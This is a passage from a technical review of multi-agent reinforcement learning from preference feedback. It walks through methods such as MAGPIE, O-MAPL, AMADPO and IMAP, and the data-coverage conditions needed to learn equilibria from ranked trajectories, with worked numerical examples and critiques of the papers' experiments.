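| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 plays A | 10 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 1 |

If both agents play B, they receive 1. An agent that switches to A alone reduces the payoff to 0, so neither labeller would approve this and the agents stay at the poor equilibrium. If they played the game forever with a discount factor of 0.99, the poor equilibrium would be worth 100 and the good one 1,000. The error bound only limits what one agent could gain by switching alone, so it doesn't cover this loss of 900.

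In practice, agents would probably find the better equilibrium in this game, because against a partner that plays at random, A earns 5 on average and B only 0.5. The example shows a limit of the theorem and is not a prediction of how MAGPIE will perform.

### What MAGPIE's experiments found

Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE on the three particle tasks that MA-TREX had used, and on a simulated production line for mobile phones. The production line has three stages: mounting components, assembly and testing. One agent runs each stage and chooses a low, medium or high speed. Higher speeds process more phones but use more energy, and phones that arrive at a full buffer cause an overflow penalty. The true reward at each step is:

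0.5 × phones finished − overflow − 0.02 × energy cost

If the line finishes four phones, overflows by one and has an energy cost of 20, the reward is 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A stage that runs too fast can hurt the next one, so the line is a reasonable test of whether rewards for individual agents still serve the team.

The researchers periodically collected new labels during training, each time for 300 pairs per agent. They compared MAGPIE with QMIX agents trained on the true reward and averaged the results over five random seeds. In cooperative navigation, MAGPIE learned slightly more slowly and ended with a slightly lower return. In the other two particle tasks and on the production line, it performed about as well as QMIX. It also kept up with QMIX when the navigation team grew from three agents to six, and took almost the same time to train.

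These results show that separate labels for each agent can replace the true reward when the labels are good. They don't show that people could provide such labels, because simple rules produced them all. The rule for the mounting stage, for instance, scored a segment on the stage's efficiency and the line's total output, and deducted points for energy use and for overflow at that stage or the next. The researchers had to decide what each agent should do, how to measure it and how to account for the effects on its neighbours, which is much of the work of writing a reward function. Training agents directly on the sum of these scores would test how much the comparisons add.

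The rules also help satisfy the theory's assumptions because they penalise an agent for harming the next stage. MAGPIE adds a loss term that penalises an agent's reward model for ranking one segment above another with a higher predicted team return. Removing the term made little difference, apart from slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues explain that their labellers already considered the team's objective, so such conflicts were rare. Labels based only on each agent's own performance would test the term better.

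The researchers also compared MAGPIE with MAPT and with a standard method that learns one reward from team labels. MAGPIE did better than both in navigation and on the production line. But the researchers derived the team labels from the labels for individual agents, and when those conflicted, they chose the team label at random to simulate a person overwhelmed by judging several agents at once.

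This choice made the comparison much easier for MAGPIE. If three labellers chose independently and at random, they would disagree on three-quarters of the pairs. Real labels for a cooperative team agree more often, but the pairs on which they conflict are the ones that matter most for credit assignment. In the navigation example, agent 2's labeller might prefer the first recording and agent 3's the second, because agent 3 at least moved in it. A competent team labeller would notice that the first team covered more landmarks. The random label discards this information, while MAGPIE keeps both labels.

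The comparison therefore shows that labels for individual agents are better than team labels from someone who guesses in difficult cases, but not that they are better than competent team labels. The researchers could have tested this by ranking the conflicting pairs by true return. The simulated guessing isn't based on human data, so it would also help to measure how often people guess when they judge whole teams. MAGPIE also uses three labels for each pair in a three-agent team, so a fair comparison would allow the team-level methods more pairs.

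### Comparisons limited to an agent's neighbours

In large networks, such as a city's traffic lights, judging the whole team and isolating one agent may both be impractical. In *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) limit each comparison to an agent's neighbourhood and a fixed number of steps. If four agents form a chain and each neighbourhood extends one link, the evaluators for agent 1 compare recordings of agents 1 and 2 only, while those for agent 2 compare recordings of agents 1, 2 and 3.

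The method updates each agent's policy directly from preferences, without a reward model. Each agent makes a small random change to its policy, and the team's behaviour is recorded with and without the changes. If 62% of an agent's evaluators prefer the new behaviour in its neighbourhood, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that the return there rose by ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49. The agent then moves its policy further in the direction of its change. It would have moved the other way if the evaluators had preferred the old behaviour. The neighbours' changes also affect the result, but they are independent of the agent's own change, so their influence averages out over many updates.

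The researchers prove that the error from ignoring distant agents and later steps shrinks exponentially as the neighbourhood and the recordings grow. However, their bound on this error is very loose for small neighbourhoods. With the settings of their main experiment (one link, 20 steps and a discount factor of 0.9), the bound is about four times the largest gradient their assumptions allow.

The method worked much better than this bound suggests. On a small grid where four agents had to reach a common goal, it came close to the best possible return and did better than two other methods, one of which used the true rewards. In a hunting task with 20 agents, it again beat both, and larger neighbourhoods improved the results.

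The main obstacle is the number of judgements needed. The grid experiment used 1,000 simulated evaluators for each pair of recordings and 500 pairs per agent, or two million judgements for each update of the four policies. The hunting task used 400,000 per update. Dai and colleagues note that a preference model could supply the judgements instead of people, but someone would first have to train it on comparisons of neighbourhoods.

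## Can agents learn from rankings without a separate reward model?

Most of the methods so far fit a reward model to the rankings and then train policies on its scores. Bui and colleagues argue that combining these two stages makes training unstable, that the reward model needs many comparisons to cover the possible states and actions, and that a mismatch between the stages can produce a poor policy.

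A policy can exploit errors in a reward model, because the reward model is trained only to order recorded trajectories correctly, while the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model overrates a rare formation of StarCraft units. If two of 2,000 recordings contain the formation, the error hardly affects the reward model's loss, but the team may learn to use the formation in every battle.

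How much a learned reward hurts performance depends on the policy-training algorithm. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small language models to summarise forum posts together. An algorithm with a centralised critic scored 95.2% with the true reward but 23.9% with a reward learned from preferences. A simpler algorithm without a critic fell from 93.5% to 86.3%. The researchers explain that a critic fitted to an inaccurate reward adds errors of its own.

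### From a value function to a reward

O-MAPL has no separate reward model. It fits a value function directly to the preferences and derives the policies from it. The starting point is an objective that favours high rewards but penalises the team for departing from μ, the policy that produced the recordings. At each step the team receives:

r(s, a) − β × ln(π(a|s) / μ(a|s))

Here s is the state, a is the joint action, π is the team's policy and β is the strength of the penalty. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking joint action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The value of the state itself is a "soft" maximum over the joint actions:

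V(s) = β × ln Σ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a) / β)

For example, suppose the recorded teams chose between two joint actions equally often, the actions have Q-values of 2 and 0, and β is 1. Then V is ln(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43, which lies between the average of 1 and the maximum of 2. The optimal policy multiplies each action's recorded frequency by exp((Q − V) / β), so it chooses the first action with probability 0.5 × 1.76 = 0.88 and the second with probability 0.12.

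The Bellman equation says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Rearranging it gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × expected V(next state)

If an action has a Q-value of 2 and always leads to a state worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the action's reward must be 2 − 0.99 = 1.01. Every Q-function implies exactly one reward function in this way.

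O-MAPL sums these implied rewards over each trajectory and puts the totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss has the same form as with an ordinary reward model, but training adjusts Q, which also determines the policy, so no separate algorithm is needed to find behaviour that scores well.

Two further terms in the training objective make this workable. The first is x − x²/2 for every implied reward x. It is highest at x = 1, so it stops the rewards from growing without limit, as they otherwise could under the cross-entropy loss.

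The second keeps V equal to the soft maximum. Calculating the soft maximum directly means summing over all joint actions, and 20 units with 26 actions each have about 2 × 10²⁸ joint actions. O-MAPL instead minimises the average of exp(z) − z − 1 over the recorded actions, where z = (Q − V) / β. This average is smallest when the mean of exp(z) is 1, which is the soft-maximum formula rearranged.

### One value for the team, one policy for each agent

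A single Q-function for the whole team would be hard to learn and would not tell an agent how to act on its own observations. O-MAPL therefore gives each agent its own local values, qᵢ and vᵢ, and combines them linearly:

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + b

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b

The weights are never negative, and a further network sets them according to the situation.

Bui and colleagues prove that with linear mixing, the preference loss is convex in the local Q-values and convex in the mixing weights, and the loss for V is convex in the local state values. These properties do not hold with a two-layer mixing network. Bui and colleagues conclude that linear mixing makes training more stable.

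The preference loss is convex in either the Q-values or the weights when the other is held fixed, but not in both together, because the two are multiplied. The local values also come from neural networks, so training can still end at a poor fit, as it can with MA-TREX.

Each agent learns its policy by copying its own recorded actions, each weighted by exp((Q − V) / β). In the example above, the first joint action has a weight of 1.76 and the second 0.24. The weights come from the team's values, but each agent's policy uses only that agent's observations, so the agents can act separately after training.

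Bui and colleagues prove that if every agent finds the best policy for its own weighted copying problem, the agents' policies together are the best solution to the team's copying problem, among policies in which agents choose independently. The team's problem splits into one problem per agent because the logarithm of a joint action's probability is the sum of the logarithms of the individual probabilities. This holds even with non-linear mixing. A second theorem, which expresses each policy through the agent's local values, further requires that the mixing is linear and that the recorded agents chose independently.

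Consistency doesn't guarantee good coordination. Suppose two robots must pass an obstacle on the same side, either left or right. The recordings contain all four combinations equally often, and the two matching ones have equally high weights. Each robot then learns to go left half the time, so they choose different sides in half of their attempts. No pair of independent policies fits the weighted data more closely, but the robots would do far better if both always went left.

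### O-MAPL against two-stage training

Bui and colleagues used 2,000 pairs for each of the 19 StarCraft battles and 1,000 pairs for each of three robots in Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Their two-stage baseline fitted a reward model to the same pairs, then used it to train policies with OMIGA, an offline algorithm for teams. O-MAPL had a higher win rate than this baseline in all 19 battles, whether a script or GPT-4o labeled the pairs.

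The advantage grew with the size of the team. The table shows average win rates, rounded to whole percentages, for script labels in the 15 battles from the newer version of the StarCraft challenge:

| Method | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O-MAPL | 43 | 32 | 26 |
| Direct learning, unweighted sum of local values | 41 | 28 | 24 |
| Direct learning, each agent separately | 27 | 18 | 13 |
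| Reward model, then OMIGA | 39 | 24 | 12 |
| Cloning the preferred trajectories | 30 | 22 | 18 |

Removing the reward model doesn't by itself explain this pattern. Agents that learned directly from preferences but separately from one another did worse than the two-stage baseline in teams of five and ten. Most of the improvement came from combining the agents' values, and using learned weights instead of a plain sum added two to four points. The baseline was also weak in the largest teams, where cloning the preferred trajectories worked better. A stronger offline algorithm might have done better with the same reward model.

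The robot results are less decisive. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, O-MAPL's average return was 1,114, against 890 for two-stage training. On the other two robots, its leads were about 5% and 3%, smaller than either method's standard deviation. No method reached the training data's average return on Hopper (1,354) or on Ant, a four-legged robot (1,515), but every method far exceeded it on the third robot, HalfCheetah.

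Bui and colleagues acknowledge that O-MAPL still needs many comparisons, which would be a problem if people had to provide them. All the methods trained on the same number of pairs, so the main results don't show that direct learning needs fewer. Direct learning also doesn't stop errors from carrying over into the policy. With β = 1, overestimating Q by 1 multiplies the weight on that example by 2.7.

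### Using the policy in place of the reward

Agent-aware direct preference optimisation, or AMADPO, trains policies without a separate reward model or a value function. Kou and colleagues designed it for recordings in which good and poor agents play on the same team. It adapts a language-model training technique that uses the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward.

For each recorded action, AMADPO calculates how much more likely the current policy is to choose it than the policy that produced the data:

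α × ln(π(action) / μ(action))

The method averages these numbers over each agent's part of a segment, takes a weighted sum over the agents, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Lowering the loss makes the actions in the preferred segment more likely relative to those in the other. The constant α sets the scale.

Kou and colleagues first train a preference predictor on 500 pairs labelled for both the team and the individual agents. The predictor then provides the agents' weights, as well as team labels for 3,000 unlabelled pairs. So AMADPO still has two stages and a learned scoring model, but it doesn't use reinforcement learning to maximise the scores.

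In a preferred segment, AMADPO gives more weight to agents with higher scores. If three agents score 2, 2 and 0, their weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so training mostly reinforces the two good agents' behaviour. AMADPO reverses this order in the losing segment. If the agents there score 2, 0 and 0, the good agent's weight is 0.06 and each poor agent's is 0.47. Without the reversal, the good agent would have a weight of 0.79, and training would mainly discourage its behaviour.

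Training imitates good agents in the preferred segment and limits how much it discourages them in the losing one. Kou and colleagues describe this as learning from good agents in both segments, but even with reversed weights, nothing in the loss makes a good agent's actions in the losing segment more likely.

AMADPO's average return over the 24 StarCraft datasets was 9.6. Two single-agent direct methods that the researchers adapted to teams, CPL and DPPO, averaged 7.1 and 6.1. AMADPO had the highest return of the preference-based methods on 17 datasets. It also did better than ICQ with the true reward on 19 datasets, though ICQ's average was close at 8.9.

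AMADPO beat the true reward, but it also had the script's labels for individual agents, which contain information that the team reward lacks. The comparison therefore reflects the value of those labels as much as that of direct optimisation. CPL and DPPO also lacked the predictor and its agent weights.

In a separate test on two battles, reversing the weights raised the return by about 2 to 3.5 points. This evidence is shaky because the same four averages for the weaker variant also appear, with two of them swapped, in a test of a different design choice, so at least one set may be a copying error.

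### Preferences from a single reward at the end

O-MAPL and AMADPO learn from fixed recordings. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2025, applies O-MAPL's approach to agents that learn while they play. Its method, IMAP, is for tasks where the team gets a reward only at the end of an episode.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The team plays a batch of episodes.
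2. IMAP compares pairs of episodes and prefers the one with the higher final reward. In another version, a small language model judges summaries of the episodes.
3. It fits the local and team values to these preferences, as O-MAPL does.
4. It recovers a reward for every step from the values and uses these rewards to improve the policies with a form of PPO.

IMAP recovers a reward for the team and a local reward for each agent. The team's reward is Q − γV(next state), and each agent's local reward is qᵢ − γvᵢ(next state). Apart from a constant, the team's reward is the weighted sum of the local ones. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and local rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Under an ordinary shared reward, the third agent would receive 1.1 like the others, but IMAP gives it a local reward of −1.

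The centralised critic learns from the team's reward. Each agent's policy learns from a local advantage, which estimates how much better the agent's action was than expected by combining its local reward with the change in the team's estimated value. The researchers state that the weighted local advantages add up to the team's advantage, apart from a constant. This is wrong for larger teams under their printed formula, because each agent's advantage includes the whole change in team value. With three agents, the sum counts that change three times. Each agent can still get a sensible update, since it uses only its own advantage.

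The researchers also prove that the method eventually recovers the true reward, up to a constant difference in each trajectory's return. The proof assumes noisy preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model and unlimited observations of every possible pair. IMAP's basic version doesn't meet the first condition, because it always ranks the episode with the higher reward first. It also discards the size of the difference between the rewards.

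IMAP nevertheless worked well in practice. These are average win rates over six StarCraft battles with Protoss and Terran units:

| Method | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| PPO on the final reward alone | 9.2 |
| Direct preference learning with weighted cloning | 16.4 |
| Separate reward model, then PPO | 24.2 |
| IMAP, preferences from final rewards | 34.2 |
| IMAP, preferences from a language model | 38.5 |

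IMAP also did better than all the baselines on four simulated robots. Its average return on HalfCheetah was 3,854, against 2,479 with a separate reward model and 1,824 with the final reward alone.

The second row of the table is the closest online equivalent of O-MAPL, and it did worse than two-stage training. IMAP did better than both by recovering a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it. These results support learning a reward through a value function, but they don't show that agents can do without a reward.

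The local signals seem to explain only a small part of the improvement. In the ten-against-ten battles, replacing a shared advantage with local ones raised win rates by about two percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Even the version with a shared advantage won 31.7% of the Protoss battles, compared with 21.4% for the separate reward model.

### What agents gain and lose

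Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly, in teams of two language models. One method fits a reward model and then trains the agents on it. The other, like AMADPO, uses the agents' own probabilities in place of a reward, but without agent weights. A fixed scoring function labelled the comparisons. The agents either worked separately or had a coordinator with access to all their information. The table gives scores or success rates in percent:

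| Task | Separate agents, reward model | Separate agents, direct | Coordinator, reward model | Coordinator, direct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising posts | 86.3 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 87.4 |
| Writing code | 61.0 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 65.8 |
| Calling software tools | 22.7 | 15.6 | 38.5 | 48.3 |
| Planning trips | 70.5 | 41.5 | 76.4 | 73.6 |

With separate agents, the reward model did better than learning directly from rankings on three of the four tasks. With a coordinator, each approach did better on two. The reward model also did better on three tasks when separate agents learned from a fixed set of only 80 comparisons, so it doesn't always need more data than the direct approach. Collecting new comparisons during training generally improved both methods.

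Direct optimisation may suit separate agents less well. Its derivation assumes that the policies can represent any distribution over joint behaviour, but when agents choose independently, the implied reward for a joint action is a sum of one term per agent. In the obstacle example, no such sum can give both matching combinations a reward of 1 and both mismatches 0. The two matches would add up to 2 and the two mismatches to 0, but any sum of separate terms gives these pairs the same total. A reward model that takes the joint action as input can represent these rewards.

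The direct methods remove a training stage, and O-MAPL's results suggest that this can help with large teams and fixed data. However, they may leave the designer without a separate reward to examine. A designer can give an ordinary reward model two situations and compare their scores, but O-MAPL's reward has to be calculated from the values before and after each step. Bui and colleagues did this calculation and found that preferred trajectories had positive average returns and rejected ones had negative average returns in all 19 battles. This shows that the values fit the labels, but not that the reward would be right for new behaviour.

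Recovering a reward from Q can also magnify errors. If a team earns 1 per step indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.99, both Q and the next state's V are 100, and the recovered reward is Q − 0.99V = 100 − 99 = 1. Overestimating Q by 1% while V stays at 100 doubles the recovered reward to 2.

Errors like this make the reward harder to reuse. If a designer retrains a team after its robots get faster motors, a reward model that scores landmarks covered and collisions still applies, but Q reflects what the old robots could achieve from each state. Subtracting the next state's value should remove this dependence if both values are accurate. AMADPO's policies are harder to reuse because their implied reward only measures how far they have moved from the behaviour in the data.

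All three multi-agent methods are for cooperative tasks, and Bui and colleagues expect settings that mix cooperation and competition to need different methods. O-MAPL's soft maximum assumes that one joint action can be best for everyone, which isn't true in the prisoner's dilemma. A two-stage method can instead fit a reward model for each agent and pass them to an algorithm that looks for a Nash equilibrium.

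## Which behaviour must the ranked data contain?

An algorithm that looks for a Nash equilibrium has to work out what each agent would gain by changing its own policy. Recordings of successful joint play may contain no information about this. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and the recordings show only matching choices. When both chose A, each earned 2, and when both chose B, each earned 1, so both players rank the A recordings higher. Nobody has recorded what happens when the choices differ. At least three games fit these data:

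| Game | Payoff for choosing A when the other chooses B | Payoff for choosing B when the other chooses A | Equilibria in fixed choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differing never pays | 0 | 0 | Both A, both B |
| B pays | 0 | 3 | Both B |
| A pays | 3 | 0 | Both A |

If both players get 0 when their choices differ, a player who alone switches from A to B drops from 2 to 0, so both choosing A is an equilibrium. If the player choosing B instead gets 3 and the other gets 0, the same switch raises the player's payoff from 2 to 3, so both choosing A is not an equilibrium. The rankings of matching choices are identical in all three games, so more recordings of them would not help identify the game.

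Randomising doesn't solve the problem either. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, the Nash gap is p + q when B is rewarded and 2(2 − p − q) when A is rewarded. Whatever the probabilities, at least one of these gaps is 4/3 or more, even though the recordings include an equilibrium of each game.

### Three levels of coverage

Coverage means that the behaviour in question has some chance of appearing in the data. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, distinguish three levels for two players with opposed interests. The definitions extend naturally to more agents. The last column applies them to ten agents who each choose one of five actions once, in a game with an equilibrium in fixed choices:

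| Coverage | What the data must include | Joint actions needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single-policy | The equilibrium itself | 1 |
| Unilateral | The equilibrium and every way in which one agent alone could deviate from it | 41 |
| Uniform | Every joint action in every state | 9,765,625 |

Unilateral coverage requires the equilibrium plus four alternatives for each of the ten agents, so the requirement grows with the sum of the agents' options rather than their product. But when the equilibrium uses every action, unilateral coverage requires every combination of actions. In matching pennies, for example, both players randomise between heads and tails, so a player who deviates alone still faces both of the opponent's choices, and the data must contain all four combinations.

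In a longer game, a deviation can last for a whole episode and lead to states that equilibrium play never reaches. If one agent in cooperative navigation abandons its landmark for ten steps, the data must show what happens next while its teammates keep following their policies. A recording in which all three agents leave their landmarks doesn't show this.

### From known rewards to rankings

Cui and Du proved that a single missing deviation can make an equilibrium impossible to learn, even when the data contain numerical rewards. In their example, the row player wants a high number and the column player a low one:

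| | Column player chooses 1 | Column player chooses 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row player chooses 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row player chooses 2 | 0 or 1 (never recorded) | 0.75 |

In equilibrium, both players choose 1 if the missing number is 0 and 2 if it is 1. The data include both of these outcomes and all but one of the deviations by a single player from each. Even so, any algorithm leaves a Nash gap of at least 0.25 in one of the two games, however many recordings it has.

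*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to general-sum games, where the agents' interests can relate in any way, and to data with preferences instead of rewards. The data are fixed pairs of trajectories with a separate label for each agent. The theory assumes that each label follows the Bradley–Terry model applied to that agent's true returns.

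Their negative result is that single-policy coverage is not enough. The proof reduces the problem to the one with known rewards:

1. Suppose an algorithm could always find an approximate equilibrium from preferences with only single-policy coverage.
2. Take any dataset with numerical rewards, add up each agent's returns, and use the Bradley–Terry formula to generate preferences.
3. Run the algorithm on these preferences. It would now solve the problem with known rewards as well.
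4. Cui and Du showed that no algorithm can do this under single-policy coverage, so the supposed algorithm cannot exist.

Unilateral coverage suffices, given enough comparisons. A learner can estimate each agent's reward, allow for uncertainty in the estimates, and choose the joint policy whose largest plausible Nash gap is smallest. It calculates this gap by assuming a low return for the policy and high returns for deviations from it.

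The three games show why this needs recorded deviations. If the data show only that rewards lie between 0 and 3 when the players choose differently, each player might gain 1 by being the only one to switch from A, so the plausible gap for both choosing A is 2. For both choosing B it is 4. Once the data show that a player who switches from A while the other stays gets 0, the plausible gap for both choosing A falls to zero.

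Rare deviations require more data. Cui and Du's bound on the Nash gap, which assumes known rewards, is proportional to √(C/n), where n is the number of recorded episodes and C measures how under-represented the necessary behaviour is. If that behaviour becomes ten times rarer, the same guarantee requires ten times as many episodes.

These theorems concern how much the data reveal, and computing the answer is a separate problem. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, adopt the same kind of preference data, and their methods for finding a Nash equilibrium are computationally intractable. (They also prove weaker guarantees against corrupted labels under unilateral coverage than under uniform coverage.)

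### Recordings must also differ from one another

When rewards must be learned from preferences rather than being known, Nika and colleagues require the data to cover differences between the compared trajectories, as well as the states and actions themselves. Suppose every comparison in cooperative navigation is between two episodes with three collisions each. Every episode contains collisions, but they cancel out of every difference in return, so a reward model can't learn from the labels how bad a collision is.

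To identify pure-strategy equilibria, in which no agent randomises, it is enough to know which option each agent prefers when the others' choices stay the same. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) shows that two games in which agents have the same preferences of this kind also have the same pure-strategy equilibria. A labeller therefore doesn't have to report how strong each preference is.

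Rankings alone don't determine the probabilities in an equilibrium where players randomise. When differing never pays, the example has a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/3. If both choosing A paid 4 instead of 2, that probability would be 1/5, although every ranking would stay the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, inconsistent labels can supply the missing information about payoff sizes, but labels from a fixed rule can't.

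The same problem affects a common substitute for the Nash equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate their choices, and none would gain on average by committing in advance to a single action. Nika and colleagues aim for this equilibrium because it is easier to compute. But whether it holds can depend on the size of the rewards. If an agent that committed would gain 1 in half of the cases and lose 2 in the other half, it would lose 0.5 on average. If the gain were 3 instead, the agent would gain 0.5 on average and the equilibrium would no longer hold, even though the preferences within each case would be the same. Barakat proves that the only coarse correlated equilibria that remain equilibria under every such change of scale are those made up entirely of Nash equilibria in fixed choices.

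### Which deviations should a designer record?

Unilateral coverage is hard to check because it refers to an equilibrium that the designer hasn't found yet. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) makes the same objection.

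Both papers replace the unknown equilibrium with a known reference policy. The data must cover what happens when one agent deviates from the reference while the others follow it. A designer can produce such data by running a reference team and replacing one agent at a time. The learning objective also penalises each agent for deviating from the reference, which keeps the learned policies closer to behaviour the data cover.

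With the penalty, however, the algorithm looks for an equilibrium of a game that penalizes departures from the reference, and this may not be an equilibrium of the original game. For example, if the reference is for both players to choose A, but a player would get a higher reward by switching to B, a large enough penalty removes the incentive to switch during training. The incentive remains in the original game.

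The penalty also doesn't remove the need for coverage. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), which studies such penalties in two-player games, proves that the learned policy stays close to the equilibrium if the estimated payoffs are accurate when only one player deviates. It still relies on unilateral coverage to make those estimates accurate. Chen and Zhang's own guarantees are for games with a single decision and observed rewards, so they don't directly extend to ranked trajectories.

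Some games need less data than the general theory requires. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes unilateral coverage as sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, but leaves open whether weaker conditions are sometimes enough. For instance, a reward model that has learned to penalise collisions may correctly give a low score to a deviation that is missing from the data, if that deviation obviously leads to a collision.

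### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in three tasks from the particle environments and in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and deliver food together. The particle tasks were cooperative navigation, cooperative reference and Tag, in which a group of predators chases a prey. The prey followed a fixed policy, so only the cooperating predators had to learn.

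The narrowest dataset contained only expert teams. Others added random play or episodes in which one weaker agent joined expert teammates, and the most varied also included whole teams of weaker agents. The episodes with one weaker agent represent unilateral deviations, but they cover only a few of the possible ones. Preferences simulated from the true returns replaced human labels.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experiments support the theory, and that expert play alone is a poor basis for learning. One reason is that comparisons between expert episodes carry little information. If two expert episodes have returns of 10 and 10.1, a Bradley–Terry labeller prefers the better one only 52% of the time. If one weaker agent lowers the return from 10 to 7, the labeller prefers the expert episode 95% of the time, giving the reward model a much clearer signal about what that agent did wrong.

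The benefit of varied recordings doesn't depend on equilibria, and a single agent would also learn more from them. All four tasks reward cooperation, so none of them tests the case where an agent gains by letting the others down. The experiments are therefore good evidence that variety helps reward learning, but much weaker evidence for the theorem's distinctive claim about deviations. A mixed-motive game would be a better test, particularly if researchers trained a new agent against each finished team and measured how much it could gain.

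### Spreading the reward and staying near the data

Zhang and colleagues added two terms to make learning from preferences work better in practice. One penalises squared differences between the rewards at neighbouring steps, which spreads the learned reward more evenly over time. For example, the preference loss can't distinguish rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 4 from rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1, because both total 4. The squared differences add up to 16 for the first sequence and 0 for the second, so the extra term favours the second. Agents then get feedback throughout the episode instead of one large reward that they may rarely reach.

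Evenly spread rewards can be wrong, though. If a cook delivers the soup on the fourth step, spreading the reward also credits the team for whatever it did on the first three. Some of those actions may have been necessary and others may have been idle waiting, but the smoothing term can't distinguish between them.

The ablations suggest that smoothing helps only in some tasks. Teams did as well or slightly better without it in Tag and Overcooked, probably because success in these games comes at particular moments, when a predator touches the prey or a cook delivers a dish. In cooperative navigation, the agents approach their landmarks gradually, so a reward spread evenly over time is closer to the true reward.

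The other term penalises behaviour that is unusual in the data, to stop the agents from exploiting the reward model's errors on such behaviour. A simple penalty of this kind adds the natural logarithm of an action's estimated probability to its reward. An action that the recorded agents chose half the time loses 0.69, and one they chose 1% of the time loses 4.6. Zhang and colleagues report that their penalty made training more stable and effective.

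For a team with a shared goal, the main risk is that the penalty also discourages rare but excellent play. In a mixed-motive game, the penalty can hide the deviations that unilateral coverage is supposed to reveal. Suppose each player earns 2 when both choose A, a player who switches to B alone earns 3, and the recorded players chose A 99% of the time. With the logarithmic penalty, switching alone appears to earn 3 − 4.6 = −1.6, while staying with A appears to earn 2 − 0.01 = 1.99. Both choosing A therefore looks stable, although either player could gain 1 by switching.

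The theoretical method avoids this mistake by using a pessimistic estimate of the value of the policy under consideration and an optimistic estimate for deviations from it. Penalizing everything unusual makes both estimates pessimistic.

### Collecting labels during training

A natural response to these problems is to have the agents collect new recordings as they learn and a labeller compare them, so that the data follow the current policies. MA-TREX does this in its iterations, and so does MAGPIE, whose theory would otherwise require data on every relevant state and action. When Mu and colleagues removed both the ongoing labels and the recalculation of rewards for old experience, MAGPIE no longer learned successfully in cooperative navigation.

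The case for new labels is strongest when policies move far from the original data. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, treat the training of a language model as a game between two models, each trying to give the response that a labeller prefers. Their guarantee for fixed data depends on a condition similar to unilateral coverage, but they consider this condition unrealistic for long responses. They cite earlier training in which the average ratio of the new model's probability for a response to the original model's exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion. They therefore also developed a method that requests labels during training.

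The drawback is that the labeller must remain available and the agents must keep acting in the environment, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. With 300 comparisons per agent in each round, as in MAGPIE, a team of six needs 1,800 labels per round. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number of labels by collecting trajectory pairs in batches and selecting the most informative comparisons. Their method is for a single agent, and such results are not guaranteed to hold for multiple agents. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for online preference learning do not apply to its game-theoretic setting.

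New recordings also may not contain the right deviations. If both players have settled on A, most new recordings will show both choosing A again. Random exploration produces single unusual actions but rarely a sustained change of policy. Suppose an agent has five actions and picks one at random on 5% of steps. It then has a 1% chance of taking any particular unusual action, and a one in ten billion chance of following a particular five-step detour.

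The designer could search for profitable deviations properly by holding the other agents' policies fixed, training one agent to do as well as it can against them, and having a labeller compare the results. Repeating this for every agent multiplies the training and the labelling. The search also has to continue as the policies change, because a deviation that was harmless against the earlier policies may be profitable against the new ones.

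Barakat's method learns directly from lone deviations, which can work in some games. In each round, every player gets one comparison between two of its own actions while the others' actions stay fixed, and then adjusts its behaviour. If a single underlying score ranks every player's deviations correctly, and certain other conditions hold, the players almost surely converge to the set of Nash equilibria. The theorem covers games with one continuous choice per round, and the comparisons require someone to evaluate actions that a player may not have taken.

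### Why shared goals are more forgiving

In a fully cooperative game, all agents share one reward, so any deviation that benefits one agent benefits the whole team. The best joint policy is therefore always an equilibrium, and a designer can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions. For a single agent with known rewards, data on the best policy are enough if the algorithm is suitably cautious about behaviour the data don't cover.

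When players share a payoff, missing data can hide an outcome that is better for both, but not one in which a player gains at the other's expense. For example, if both players receive 2 when they choose A, an unseen combination might pay them 3 each, but it can't pay one player 3 and the other 0. Varied recordings are still useful because the team can settle for a poor equilibrium or follow a reward model that overrates an unseen combination.

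Some games with conflicting interests also have a single score that tracks every agent's incentive to deviate. Chen and Zhang study games where this is approximately true. If the score misstates the gain from any deviation by at most α, then no agent can gain more than 2α by deviating from the joint policy with the highest score. Maximising the score therefore finds an approximate equilibrium, which is much easier than solving a general game.

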